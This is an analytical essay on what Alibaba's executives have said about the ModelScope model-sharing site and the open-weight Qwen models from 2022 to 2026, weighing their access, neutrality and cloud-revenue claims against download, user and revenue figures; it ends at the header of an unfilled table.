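# What Alibaba's executives have said about ModelScope and open-source AI, 2022 to 2026

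## The launch of ModelScope and the case for wider access, 2022 to 2023

ModelScope is a website where developers share, test and download artificial intelligence (AI) models. Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company, launched it in November 2022 under the Chinese name Moda (魔搭). *AI 开源生态的全球价值与实践探索* (戴, 周 and colleagues, 2026), a paper by ModelScope staff, also names the open-source committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, as a co-founder. Since August 2023, Alibaba has also let anyone download many of the models in its Qwen family (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese).

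Alibaba's executives have explained both decisions many times, in interviews, conference speeches and calls with investors. In 2022 and 2023 they talked mostly about access, saying that free, ready-made models would let small companies and universities use AI that they could not afford to build. By 2026 they were emphasizing cloud revenue and national independence.

In practice, a trained model is a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and adapt the model. If anyone can download them, the model is called open-weight. Alibaba's executives usually call such models "open source", although stricter definitions of that term also require the training code and information about the training data.

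### The company, the speakers and the outlets

Alibaba's main business is online shopping, through its Taobao and Tmall platforms. Its cloud unit, Alibaba Cloud, was founded in 2009 and rents computing power, storage and software to other organisations. Qu reported in *Alibaba Cloud rolls out more than 300 AI models via new open* that the unit brought in 9 per cent of group revenue when ModelScope opened. Alibaba Cloud presents its new products every year at the Apsara Conference (Yunqi in Chinese) in Hangzhou. Most of the statements from this period come from the 2022 and 2023 conferences or the days around them.

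Jeff Zhang (Zhang Jianfeng) spoke at the 2022 conference as president of Alibaba Cloud Intelligence, the cloud division. When MIT Technology Review interviewed him in 2018, he was Alibaba's chief technology officer and head of DAMO Academy, the group's research institute. Alibaba founded DAMO in 2017 alongside a plan to spend more than $15 billion on research over three years, according to Sun (2017), in *Alibaba Aims to “Master the Laws” of AI and Put Virtual Helpers*. At the end of December 2022, Zhang moved to concentrate on research and development, according to a headline in Alizila's *DAMO Academy* listing.

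Zhou Jingren matters more to the history of ModelScope. He joined Alibaba from Microsoft in 2015 and worked in its research labs and on its shopping and payment businesses. In November 2022 he was a vice president of DAMO Academy, and a year later he was chief technology officer (CTO) of Alibaba Cloud. Pandaily's *The Mind Behind Qwen3*, an English translation of a 2025 interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, describes him as the main decision-maker on Alibaba's open-source large models. His biography in *Efficient and Reliable Systems for Building Foundation Models at Scale* (Zhou, 2026) lists his current posts as chief scientist and senior vice president.

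Daniel Zhang was chairman and chief executive of Alibaba Group until September 2023, when co-founder Joe Tsai took over as chairman and Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) became chief executive of both the group and Alibaba Cloud. Wu's main statements on AI come from later years.

Much of this record comes from Alibaba's own media. Alizila, which published Zhou's interviews of 2022 and 2023, is the company's news site, and Alibaba Cloud reprinted the 2023 interview on its blog. Alibaba also owns the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper that discloses this when it reports on the company. These outlets are good evidence of what the executives wanted the public to hear, but weaker evidence that it was true, partly because nobody challenged the speakers. Alizila asked Zhou in 2022 why it was important to lower the threshold for AI research, whereas LatePost, three years later, asked him about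 a former colleague's remark that the company in first place keeps its models closed and the company in second place opens them.

### Downloading a model and renting one

In August 2023 Alibaba released Qwen-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters (or weights), on ModelScope. *Alibaba Cloud Vows to Bet on AI Revolution and Stay Committed to* (Li, 2023) reported that businesses could use it commercially for free. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up about 14 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one high-end consumer graphics card. A developer who has the weights can run the model offline and train it further on their firm's documents, and Alibaba has no technical means of taking the copy back.

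On 31 October Alibaba announced Tongyi Qianwen 2.0, with "a few hundreds of billions of parameters". The public could use it through a website and mobile apps. Developers could pay to use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send questions to the model on Alibaba's computers and receive answers. Alibaba keeps the weights and can change the model, raise the price or withdraw the service.

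Free weights help people with little money most when the model is small. The weights of Tongyi Qianwen 2.0 would fill several hundred gigabytes in the same format, so a small firm that somehow obtained them would still need a server with several specialised processors. Most small users of the largest models would end up renting machines either way, though having the weights would let them choose the provider.

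### The launch of 3 November 2022

ModelScope opened on the first day of the 2022 Apsara Conference with more than 300 models for computer vision, language and audio, which DAMO Academy had developed over the previous five years. Alibaba Group's launch release, *Alibaba Cloud Launches ModelScope Platform and New Solutions to Lower the Threshold* (2022), describes more than 150 of the models as the best in the world at their tasks. It highlights two large ones: OFA (One-For-All), with 6 billion parameters, which captions images and answers questions about them, and a Tongyi model with 5 billion parameters, which turns text into pictures.

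Visitors to the website could test a model for free and see results within minutes. They could also fine-tune it, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of their own examples. They could then run the adapted model on Alibaba Cloud, on another company's cloud or on local machines. The strongest reason to call the launch open is that people could use the models elsewhere without ever becoming Alibaba's customers.

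Nearly everything on the site at launch came from Alibaba. The company wrote in the English release that independent developers had contributed "dozens" of models, and Zhou spoke of a few dozen. The Chinese version, Alibaba Group's *阿里雲推出 ModelScope開源模型即服務平台及全新解決方案促進商業創新* (2022), gives the number as a little over ten. Alibaba said the platform was for "global developers and researchers", but the interface was only in Chinese. An English version followed in 2024, according to Alizila.

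ModelScope was not the main focus of the conference either. In the release, Jeff Zhang discusses cloud computing in general and lower barriers for companies that adopt it, but does not mention AI models. The Chinese business outlet 扬帆出海 (2022) reported that he argued the cloud would reshape computer hardware, and that he planned for Alibaba's own processors to supply 20 per cent of the cloud's new computing power over the next two years. In software, the outlet considered Alibaba Cloud's move to "serverless" products the most important change. These products bill customers for the computing they use and spare them from managing servers. Qu, at the *South China Morning Post*, however, led with ModelScope and interpreted it as the latest attempt to win corporate clients for the cloud.

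### Zhou's argument from scarcity

Zhou made the fullest case for the site on launch day, in his interview with Alizila. He said AI research typically needs a lot of computing power, a sizable amount of data and a good algorithm. Many small companies and research institutes do not have these. If somebody who has them trains a model and gives it away, the others can adapt it to their own purposes and avoid most of the cost.

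A small retailer that wanted automatic captions for its product photographs would need a huge collection of captioned images, specialists to design the model, and weeks on expensive processors to build one from scratch. If it started from OFA, it would need some photographs of its own, a modest amount of further training, and a machine to run the model.

This reasoning holds better for some of the three shortages than for others. A downloaded model supplies the algorithm and, in effect, most of the data, since its weights already reflect what it learned from that data. It saves only the computing power used in the original training. The retailer still needs more to fine-tune the model and to generate every caption.

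Zhou said that smaller companies and institutes could fine-tune the models and run them online "with support from Alibaba Cloud’s robust computing power". He offered universities the same help at what he called a low cost. The models were free, but users needed computing power to run them, which Alibaba sold. Zhou was open about this, and he repeated in the same interview that users could run the models on other clouds or on their own machines.

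How free that choice was in practice depends on how much work each route took. According to Alibaba Cloud's *How AI Platforms Turn Dreams into Reality*, a condensed account of Jia Yangqing's talk on Alibaba's AI platform at the same conference, Jia described ModelScope as connecting seamlessly to deployment on PAI, Alibaba Cloud's system for building and running AI. A firm with few engineers, the kind Zhou had in mind, would probably take the ready-made route. That seems a mild form of steering, and users who disliked it could still take the model weights elsewhere.

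Zhou's examples in 2022, a small firm that runs its business on cheap AI and a university that speeds up its research, illustrated what might happen. He could not yet offer evidence that it would.

### Models as a third layer

A year later Zhou gave a second interview, Alizila's *Q&A*, this time as Alibaba Cloud's CTO. Parts of it repeat the launch release almost word for word, including those on free tests, the choice of where to run a model and the commitment to "transparent and inclusive technology". Alizila says it edited the interview, so these parts are better read as company policy than as Zhou's thoughts in conversation.

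Model-as-a-Service (MaaS) is Alibaba Cloud's name for offering trained models as ready-to-use services. The company had already applied the term to ModelScope at the launch, and Zhou now presented it as the top of three layers. The bottom layer is infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS), the rented computing that a company needs to build and train AI. The middle layer is platform-as-a-service (PaaS), the tools for developing AI. The models in the top layer include general language models and industry-specific versions, which Alibaba had begun to develop with partners in fields such as petrochemicals, electricity and finance.

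Zhou explained the reasoning behind the scheme more fully to LatePost in 2025. Cloud customers first bought basic resources such as processing and storage, and later bought platforms for handling data. He saw a trained model as a higher-order product because it combines data and computation, and therefore as the natural next product for a cloud company to offer.

The three-layer scheme adds a commercial reason for offering free models. In the 2022 interview, a model was chiefly something that DAMO's researchers had made and other people lacked. In the three-layer scheme, it is also part of a range of cloud services. Users still benefit from access to a free model, and Alibaba can earn money two layers down when they rent processors to run it.

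Zhou later told LatePost that Alibaba Cloud was the first in the industry to propose MaaS, in the autumn of 2022, and that the idea drew little interest at the time. *阿里云AI大模型“狂飙”* (李, 2025) reports that he repeated the point about timing at the 2025 Apsara Conference and added that the whole industry now accepts the approach. The release of 3 November 2022 supports his date, since it uses the term, and OpenAI's ChatGPT appeared at the end of that month. The coverage of chips and serverless products also fits his memory that few people noticed. Only Alibaba's word supports the much larger claim that nobody had proposed the idea earlier.

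Zhou now had a few examples to support the benefits he had predicted. Outside developers had combined several ModelScope models into FaceChain, an application that makes a portrait from one or two photographs, and Alibaba had used it to create digital portraits for elderly people in China. A programming contest had also offered free cloud computing among its prizes. These examples show that people were building things with the models, but not that small firms or universities were doing work they could not have done before. The total of 100 million downloads that Alizila reported does not show this either, because it does not separate downloads by small start-ups from those by large technology companies.

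Zhou also used different terms for different models. He said Alibaba had "open-sourced" Qwen-7B, two models that interpret both images and text, and a language model with 14 billion parameters. He called the newest and largest models "publicly available", meaning that anyone could use them through the website or the app. He presented the small models as a cheaper option that smaller companies preferred. That may well have been true, but those companies could not get the weights of the largest models.

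### Tsai's "most open cloud"

Joe Tsai used the word "open" in yet another sense. On 31 October 2023, in his first public speech as chairman, he told the Apsara Conference that Alibaba aimed to be "the most open cloud in the era of AI" (Cao, *Alibaba’s cloud unit now serves 80% of Chinese tech companies and half*, South China Morning Post, 2023). Outlets outside the Alibaba group also reported this aim, including BTW Media in *Apsara 2023 opens with cutting edge AI and the quest for the* (2023). Tsai's purpose sounded close to Zhou's. He wanted AI to become easy and affordable for everyone to develop and use, and he mentioned small and medium-sized businesses in particular. He also recalled Alibaba Cloud's old ambition to make computing a public service like water or electricity.

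But the evidence he offered was about customers. Tsai said that 80 per cent of China's technology companies and half of its companies developing large AI models ran on Alibaba Cloud. The figures don't measure how much computing each company bought there, so a firm with a single small service on Alibaba's machines could count as much as one that trained all its models on them. Still, the second figure makes it fairly clear that by an open cloud Tsai meant one that serves companies developing large models even though they compete with Qwen.

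In August, two months before Tsai's speech, Daniel Zhang had told investors that the best way to make money from AI was to have every AI company and every model running on Alibaba's infrastructure. For the same reason, he wanted the company's model community to offer all the good models on the market, whoever had made them. According to uSMART's *蔡崇信:冀阿里雲成爲AI時代最開放的一朵雲 助中小企提升生產力* (2023), a brokerage's news digest, Tsai promised more research spending on computing power, the AI platform and model services, which are Zhou's three layers in the same order.

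This kind of openness is valuable to a young AI company, which can rent processors from Alibaba without giving up its own models. But it does not require anyone to publish weights. Rivals pay for computing whether or not they release their models, and Alibaba could run the most open cloud in China, by Tsai's standard, without offering a single downloadable model. The 2022 launch involved a different kind of openness, which lets a developer run all of Qwen-7B on an office computer and perhaps never pay Alibaba Cloud.

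## The claims about ModelScope's size and neutrality

By autumn 2023 Zhou was calling ModelScope the largest AI model community in China, and Alibaba's executives have since cited larger and larger totals to support that claim. Alibaba supplies nearly all of these numbers itself, and the units change from one announcement to the next.

### The totals, 2022 to 2026

Ye Jieping, an Alibaba vice president, gave early figures for ModelScope in August 2023, according to the technology news site TechNode. Zhou updated them in his autumn interview with Alizila and again on 30 June 2025 at ModelScope's first developer conference, which 李 covered for the Chinese news site Huanqiu in *魔搭社区2周年* (2025). Alibaba Cloud gave the press the newest totals in March 2026, as GMT8 Press reported in *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). ModelScope staff repeated them a month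 later in *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the English edition of their paper.

Qwen needs separate rows because people also download it from other sites, above all Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main international site for sharing models. Alibaba published one download total in *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (Alibaba, 2026). In August it emailed another to Bloomberg, which published it in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). Tsai gave the latest total in a speech at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, according to *蔡崇信最新发声：模型开源才能创造可持续、普惠的时代智能* (胡, 2026).

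| Subject | Date | Who gave the figures | Models | People | Downloads | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScope | November 2022 | Alibaba Group | over 300 | none given | none given | launch release |
| ModelScope | August 2023 | Ye Jieping | over 1,000 | over 2 million developers | over 45 million | TechNode |
| ModelScope | Autumn 2023 | Zhou Jingren | over 2,300 | over 2.8 million "active developers" | over 100 million | Alizila |
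| ModelScope | June 2025 | Zhou Jingren | over 70,000 | 16 million "developers" or "users" | none given | 李 |
| ModelScope | March and April 2026 | Alibaba Cloud; ModelScope staff | 170,000 | 25 million users | none given | GMT8 Press; Dai and colleagues |
| Qwen | February 2026 | Alibaba | none given | none given | over 1 billion | Alibaba |
| Qwen | August 2026 | Alibaba | over 460 | none given | over 3 billion | Rai |
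| Qwen | November 2026 | Joe Tsai | over 470 | none given | over 4 billion | 胡 |

Ye's figure of 45 million downloads is ambiguous because TechNode seems to attribute them to Llama 2, which Meta had just released. The figure is more likely the total for the whole site, since Zhou reported a site-wide total of 100 million only a few months later.

After the 2025 Apsara Conference, the research firm Forrester put downloads of "ModelScope's open-source AI models" at over 600 million, but that total is probably for Qwen. The accounts of ModelScope's size from June 2025 and spring 2026 include numbers of models and users but no download total. Alibaba regularly announces a download total for Qwen, and 600 million in autumn 2025 would fit well with the billion it announced the following February. That fit alone isn't proof, since ModelScope's downloads might also have grown from 100 million to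 600 million in two years.

李's report from the 2025 conference also gets the starting number of models wrong. 李 writes that the number grew 200-fold, from "100+" to more than 70,000, but growth from 100 to 70,000 is 700-fold. The launch release gave the number as over 300, which makes the growth about 233-fold, so the multiple in the report is roughly right.

So the growth is real, and it has continued at about 11,000 models a month since that conference. But a "model" can be a small unit. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3开源发布*, a tutorial for one Qwen release, lists eight models that differ mainly in size and design. ModelScope is also far smaller than Hugging Face, its international counterpart, which had over 3 million public models by December 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). That is nearly 18 times ModelScope's total from the spring.

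### Downloads, accounts and active developers

Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, including automatic ones, so a company whose servers fetch the same model each time they restart can add thousands of downloads without anyone new using the model. A registered user is an account, whose owner may have tried one model in the browser and never come back. ModelScope lets people download most models without an account, according to its Hugging Face page, so the people who download models there may not be registered users.

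Zhou gave no period for his 2.8 million "active developers", and he was probably counting accounts. An active developer should be someone who has built something with the site's models or tools within a stated period, such as the past month. ModelScope had 1 million users in April 2023, 2 million developers that August, 2.8 million "active developers" in the autumn and 16 million users in June 2025. These figures seem to measure the same thing under three names. If only some of the accounts had been active in autumn 2023, the full total would have been well above 2.8 million, and growth since August would have been much faster than before. By 2025 "users" and "developers" had become interchangeable. China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) uses both words for the same 16 million in one sentence.

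For a survey in the ModelScope paper, Dai and colleagues approached more than 200,000 users and kept about 10,000 responses. Only half of the respondents had technical jobs, in AI or in other fields. Business staff can also build things with AI tools, but a total of 16 million "developers" is misleading if many of them are not developers by profession.

The survey is also relevant to Zhou's original promise to small firms and universities. About 42 per cent of respondents worked for small or medium-sized companies, 13 per cent were freelancers or entrepreneurs, and 11 per cent were students. But the questionnaire defined a large company as one with over 10,000 employees, so someone at a firm with 9,000 staff had to choose "small and medium-sized". People who answer such surveys may also be keener users than those who don't.

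The figures for ModelScope's physical workspace in Hangzhou are much smaller and easier to check. It opened in November 2025 and had over 60 developers within weeks, according to *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026). Xinhua reported in *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit highlights China's open-source AI push* (2026) that the workspace housed 249 solo entrepreneurs a year after it opened. One of them, Li Guanghui, used AI to build a hotel-booking program alone in eight months. Xinhua says this would normally take a team of five to ten people a year. Li had been a developer at a major technology company, so he is not quite the kind of user Zhou had in mind in 2022, someone without the expertise to build AI.

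### Qwen's downloads beside Google's and Meta's

In August 2026 several news outlets compared Alibaba's 3 billion downloads with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. The totals do not cover the same period or the same websites. The Google and Meta figures come from a Hugging Face report of 14 August and cover downloads from that site in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba's total is cumulative and covers all platforms, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026) and CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

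Rai wrote instead that Qwen had gained the 3 billion "in the past six months", which would make the periods nearly equal. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, attributed the 3 billion to Hugging Face.

The six-month version is very unlikely given Alibaba's other totals. The company reported over 1 billion downloads in early February. Another 3 billion by mid-August would have brought the total to 4 billion, but Tsai gave that same number in November, which would mean almost no growth since August. If 3 billion was the running total, Qwen gained about 2 billion between February and August, close to what Hugging Face recorded, and another billion by November.

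Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its own site over the same seven months, which is the figure comparable with its totals for Google and Meta. It is 4.9 times Google's total and nine times Meta's. Using Alibaba's figure of 3 billion instead would raise those multiples to about seven and thirteen, exaggerating Qwen's lead by almost half. The lead is large with either figure. China Daily (2026) reported that Qwen had already passed Meta's Llama family in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face by October 2025.

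These downloads are poor evidence of ModelScope's size. Downloads from Hugging Face in those seven months make up about two-thirds of the total Alibaba gave in August for all platforms and all years. The downloads also don't show how many people use the largest Qwen models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. This fits Zhou's remark in 2023 that smaller companies prefer smaller models, although small models are also the easiest for automated systems to download repeatedly.

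Alibaba's total for derivative models, which people make by adapting Qwen's weights, is harder to reconcile with outside data. In August the company claimed more than 300,000. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its site, well ahead of the 82,506 derived from Google's models. ModelScope had 170,000 models of all kinds in March and, at its recent pace, would have had about 225,000 by August. For ModelScope to account for the missing 150,000 or so, about two-thirds of its models would have to be Qwen derivatives that nobody had also posted on Hugging Face.

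The growth rates don't match either. Alibaba's total rose by about 100,000 between February and August. Hugging Face gained 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in that period, according to a passage from its report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research. That adds up to fewer than 40,000. Perhaps Alibaba uses a broader definition. Hugging Face's number is safer to use, and by December it had passed 170,000, roughly in line with the daily rate. A derivative in that count may not be a new product, however. Hugging Face (2026) describes individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute other people's models.

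China's industry ministry has put total downloads of all Chinese open models at over 10 billion, according to a November report in 人民日报, *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). Qwen would account for about two-fifths of that if the ministry and Alibaba count downloads the same way.

### Zhou's claim that the site is neutral

Zhou told reporters at the June 2025 conference that ModelScope had been an open, neutral and non-profit organisation from the start. According to 李, Zhou said this repeatedly. A journalist asked how models from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent, which all compete with Qwen, could coexist on the site. Zhou answered that the creators upload their models themselves and that the platform does not interfere.

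He had good evidence for this. More than 500 organisations had contributed models, and ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Google sent speakers to the conference. DeepSeek had also released some models first on ModelScope that year. By April 2026, Dai and colleagues counted over 1,000 contributing companies and institutions.

ModelScope also promotes its rivals' work. In April 2025, it published a bulletin featuring Meta's Llama 4 and a model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. In the June issue, Alibaba Group presented a ByteDance model alongside two sets of Qwen models. In the July issue, Alibaba Group picked nine of 2,662 models, including ones from Baidu, Tencent and Google, and none of the nine had Qwen in its name.

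Someone still chose those nine, and the site's staff could favour Qwen in bulletins or search results without blocking uploads, so Zhou's answer about uploads doesn't fully establish neutrality. The bulletins show no sign of favouritism, but a proper test would compare how prominently the site displays a new Qwen model and a direct competitor, and 李 reports no such data from Zhou. "From the start" is also generous, because nearly all the models at the 2022 launch were Alibaba's own.

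The non-profit part of the claim is weaker. Dai and colleagues write of "non-profit operation", which is a more modest claim than Zhou's that ModelScope is a non-profit organisation, because a company can run a website without profit and earn money from its visitors in other ways. Their overview names the site's two founders but does not name a legal entity that runs it or a board independent of Alibaba. Other sources describe it as part of the company. China Daily called it Alibaba Cloud's platform in 2025, and Alibaba Cloud included it in its "End-to-End AI Stack" in a 2026 slide presentation. When ModelScope held a developer conference in Nanjing in March 2026, the city used the event to announce closer cooperation with Alibaba and other technology companies, according to CCPIT Nanjing's *Nanjing Hosts AI Talent Summit 2026 and ModelScope Developer Conference* (2026).

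ModelScope also costs money to run. Dai and colleagues say ModelScope has provided over 100 million hours of free computing on graphics processors, or about four hours per user. At an illustrative price of one dollar an hour, that would be worth $100 million. Zhou told reporters that ModelScope offers free computing together with cloud providers, without saying how they share the cost.

The models' licence terms are fairly loose. Each model's maker chooses its licence, so a firm that downloads a DeepSeek model from ModelScope gets its rights from DeepSeek. Of the 178 larger Chinese models that Hugging Face tracked in 2026, 81 per cent used Apache 2.0 or MIT, standard licences that allow commercial use.

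Alibaba has more influence once a user needs a machine to run the model. ModelScope offers a ready-made cloud programming environment one click from the models, and in April 2025 it added Tongyi Lingma, Alibaba's coding assistant. Alibaba Cloud's Qwen3 tutorial opens with trial offers for three of the company's paid services. But Zhou pointed out that ModelScope also supports tools such as Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer.

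Hosting competitors' models also helps Alibaba's cloud business, as Daniel Zhang's remarks to investors in 2023 implied. Alibaba still earns revenue when a customer chooses a DeepSeek model over Qwen on ModelScope and rents processors from Alibaba Cloud to run it.

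## The commercial argument and the models kept closed

Alibaba can earn money from its free Qwen models in the same indirect way. Developers try a model because it costs nothing, and some later rent processors from Alibaba Cloud to adapt it or to run it for their users (inference). Others pay to use it through Alibaba's API.

Alibaba's executives took some time to say this plainly. Meanwhile, the company was selling access to most of its Max models, the largest and most capable of each Qwen generation, without releasing their weights.

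### How the argument took shape

At the 2024 Apsara Conference, Wu saw AI's greatest potential in "taking over the digital world and transforming the physical one", rather than in one or two new phone apps, according to a short recap in KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025).

In February 2025, Tsai argued for open models without mentioning the cloud business. DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese start-up, had just alarmed investors with open models that seemed far cheaper to train than American ones. Tsai's response, an opinion article in the *South China Morning Post* titled *Rethinking AI development*, argued that the race to build the smartest model mattered less than useful applications. The full text, which Malaysia SME reprinted as *It is no longer about who has the most advanced AI model*, is mostly about cost and access.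 Tsai wrote that smaller companies could build on open models and that an online shopping assistant does not need a trillion parameters. He praised open source because anyone can run a model "on the infrastructure of their choice". That choice gives customers a good reason to like open models, but it is also the main weakness in the commercial argument, because they need not choose Alibaba's infrastructure.

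Two months later LatePost asked Zhou whether Alibaba might lose the chance to sell closed models by open-sourcing. In Pandaily's translation, he replied that senior managers had held no heated discussions about it. He gave two reasons for releasing weights. The first was that models would become a basic input to production, and free access would spread them faster. The second was that outside developers would help improve them. He added that companies could try a free model in their business without hesitation, which is the first step of the commercial argument. He did not say that those companies would then become cloud customers, but he did say that models and the cloud had equal priority at Alibaba because neither could succeed without the other.

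Zhou also thought staying closed was riskier, because open technology at least catches up with closed technology and often overtakes it. If he is right, a closed Qwen would soon compete with free models of similar quality, and keeping it closed would protect very little revenue. This was a reasonable worry so soon after DeepSeek's success. But a company can sell its best model while open models are catching up.

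Tsai gave the clearest version of the commercial argument at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2026. He distinguished companies that only make models, which struggle to earn money from open ones, from "full-stack" companies such as Alibaba and Google, which also own the computing infrastructure and the applications. According to Alibaba's report, he said the company was earning money because people were "training, developing and running inference for their models on our infrastructure". "Their models" covers models that customers train from scratch as well as adaptations of Qwen, so the revenue Tsai described does not all depend on free weights.

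Tsai was blunter when Tang Heiwai, a business school dean, asked how Alibaba made money "by being so generous". He answered, "We don't make money from AI". *China's AI firms scaled up on open-source models* reports this answer, interprets it as referring to the models themselves, and adds that Alibaba charges for inference and cloud services.

Tsai made the strategy sound less planned in an interview at Stanford, published in March (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). He said Alibaba had to invest in its model, its infrastructure and its consumer app, which he called equally important, without focusing on today's return. He said the three had come about at different times, with "no grand design to begin with", and that Alibaba would have stopped investing in the language model if it had failed. The full-stack argument may therefore be partly an after-the-fact explanation for businesses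 Alibaba already had. The argument could still be right, but Tsai's account is a reason to doubt that Alibaba had a worked-out plan to sell more computing when it released Qwen-7B in 2023.

### Qwen as the Android of AI

Wu put open source at the centre of his Apsara keynote on 24 September 2025. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he predicted that large models would become the next operating system, the layer between users, software and computing power. He also predicted that a "Super AI Cloud" would become the next computer, and that perhaps only five or six companies in the world could run one. He concluded from the first prediction that Qwen should take "the path of openness" and aim to become the "Android" of the AI era. Open models, he said, would create far more value and reach far more uses than closed ones.

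Google gives away Android's basic code, and many phone makers have built on it. Google earns money from search, advertising and its app store, which come with most Android phones outside China. Phone makers that want those apps have to accept Google's terms, so Google has a contractual hold on many of the companies that use its free software. A company that downloads an open Qwen model has no comparable obligation to use Alibaba Cloud. The Android comparison is therefore a better guide to how Qwen might spread than to how Alibaba would earn money from it.

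Zhou had also cited Android, along with Spark, an open-source system for processing large amounts of data. Spark may be the closer parallel, because any cloud company can offer it to customers, whether or not it helped write the code.

Wu's two predictions are also slightly at odds. He called using models through an API a "primitive stage", like the era when users shared a mainframe through terminals, and said models would in future run on all kinds of devices. But a cloud company cannot charge for requests that a phone or car handles by itself. Wu's answer was that demand would grow enormously, with each person using dozens or hundreds of AI agents around the clock, and that the cloud would still supply most of the computing.

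A year later, at the 2026 conference, his emphasis was different. He estimated that machines do less than 3 per cent as much thinking as humans and could eventually do 1,000 times as much, which implies growth of more than 30,000-fold. Media OutReach Newswire's *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026) quotes his target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for Alibaba Cloud by 2032. 杨's summary, *阿里吴泳铭：未来机器思考总量将达到人类的1000倍以上* (2026), lists models, chips and the cloud as his three foundations of the new era and includes no argument for open source. But on an earnings call in August 2025, Wu had named "an open-source ecosystem" as one of Alibaba's five main strengths in AI, according to Alibaba Cloud.

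His newer argument does not depend on open weights, because if machines do vastly more thinking, Alibaba can sell the computing power for it whether the models are free, closed or made by another company.

### What the revenue figures can show

Alibaba followed its account of Tsai's Dubai remarks by noting that cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the quarter ending September 2025, up from 26 per cent in the quarter before. KrASIA had earlier linked the 26 per cent growth to Qwen, writing that the open-source push "has already translated into revenue".

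AI contributed a lot to that growth. In the June quarter, AI products brought in over 20 per cent of Alibaba Cloud's revenue from outside customers, and their sales had at least doubled in a year. For every 100 yuan of that revenue, about 20 came from AI, up from 10 or less a year earlier. If revenue from outside customers grew at 26 per cent, the total rose from about 79 yuan to 100, so AI supplied roughly half of the increase or more.

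But "AI-related revenue" covers far more than the sales that free weights bring in. It can include money from a start-up training a rival to Qwen, a company running DeepSeek, or a bank paying for a closed Max model. To isolate the effect of free weights, Alibaba would have to report how much customers spend on running open Qwen models, and preferably how many of them tried a free copy first. It has given neither number alongside its growth figures.

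The timing doesn't show whether open models drove the growth either. AI revenue at least doubled in each of the nine quarters through September 2025, a run that began in the quarter when Alibaba released Qwen-7B. But one small model could hardly have doubled AI sales within weeks. The worldwide rush into AI after ChatGPT more likely caused the early growth, though open Qwen models may well have contributed later.

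Better evidence comes from Qwen3.8-Max, whose weights Alibaba released in August 2026. Liu Dayiheng, who leads the Qwen language-model project, told the 2026 Apsara Conference that the model's revenue from users had grown 8.5-fold over the previous generation within two months of release (北京商报, 2026, *云栖搭台 阿里AI等爆款*). Customers were evidently willing to pay Alibaba to run a model they could also download. However, Liu gave no starting amount, and some of the growth may have come before the weights were available, since Alibaba had previewed the model in July. Use, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), rose 12-fold, so revenue per token fell by more than a quarter.

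Alibaba is also spending heavily to meet this demand. In the second quarter of 2026, capital spending across the company was about 67.7 billion yuan, up 75 per cent, and revenue from AI cloud and computing services was about 48.4 billion yuan, up 45 per cent.

### Users who never pay Alibaba

The sizes of the free models affect how many users need a cloud. Zhou told LatePost that the Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters suited phones, the one with 8 billion suited personal computers and cars, and businesses liked the one with 32 billion best. At two bytes per parameter, the 32-billion model takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A company can therefore run it on its own machine without paying Alibaba.

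It can also rent the machine from another cloud company. KrASIA cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Alibaba Cloud had 35.8 per cent of China's AI cloud market in the first half of 2025. If Qwen's users in China chose their cloud provider as other AI customers did, Alibaba would collect a little over a third of what they spent on rented AI computing. Its share abroad is probably much smaller. Fortune's *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China* (2026) argues that Chinese developers released weights partly so that they could rely on overseas cloud providers instead of building costly computing clusters. That works for a start-up with few processors, but Alibaba announced a plan in 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan on infrastructure over three years, and when its models run on an overseas provider's cloud, a foreign competitor gets the revenue.

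Alibaba has something to offer users who could run Qwen themselves. Zhou pointed out that business customers need a service that stays fast and reliable under heavy use. A small company's own processor may also sit idle most of the night, whereas an API charges only for what the company uses. Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, went further. According to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, he called open source "a kind of IQ tax" because customers who add up all the costs would find a closed model cheaper. University of Marburg's *China’s AI Industry Accelerates Open-Source Adoption* (2025) records that Baidu itself had pledged to open its Ernie models by early 2025. Still, Li's point about hidden costs helps Alibaba, since a company that tires of running its own machines may pay Alibaba to do it.

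Zhou would add that even users who never pay help improve the technology through their feedback and adaptations. That is plausible, but he gave LatePost no example of an outside improvement that went into a later Qwen model.

This leak helps explain which models Alibaba keeps closed. A small model costs little to run, so Alibaba loses little when someone runs it elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters would fill 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so nearly everyone who used it would have to rent them. If the weights were free, every large cloud company could offer the same model and compete on price, but Alibaba can set the price of a closed one.

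### The statements beside the releases

The table sets the main releases beside what executives were saying at about the same time.

| Date | Model | Weights | Executives' statements at about that time |
|---|---|---|---|
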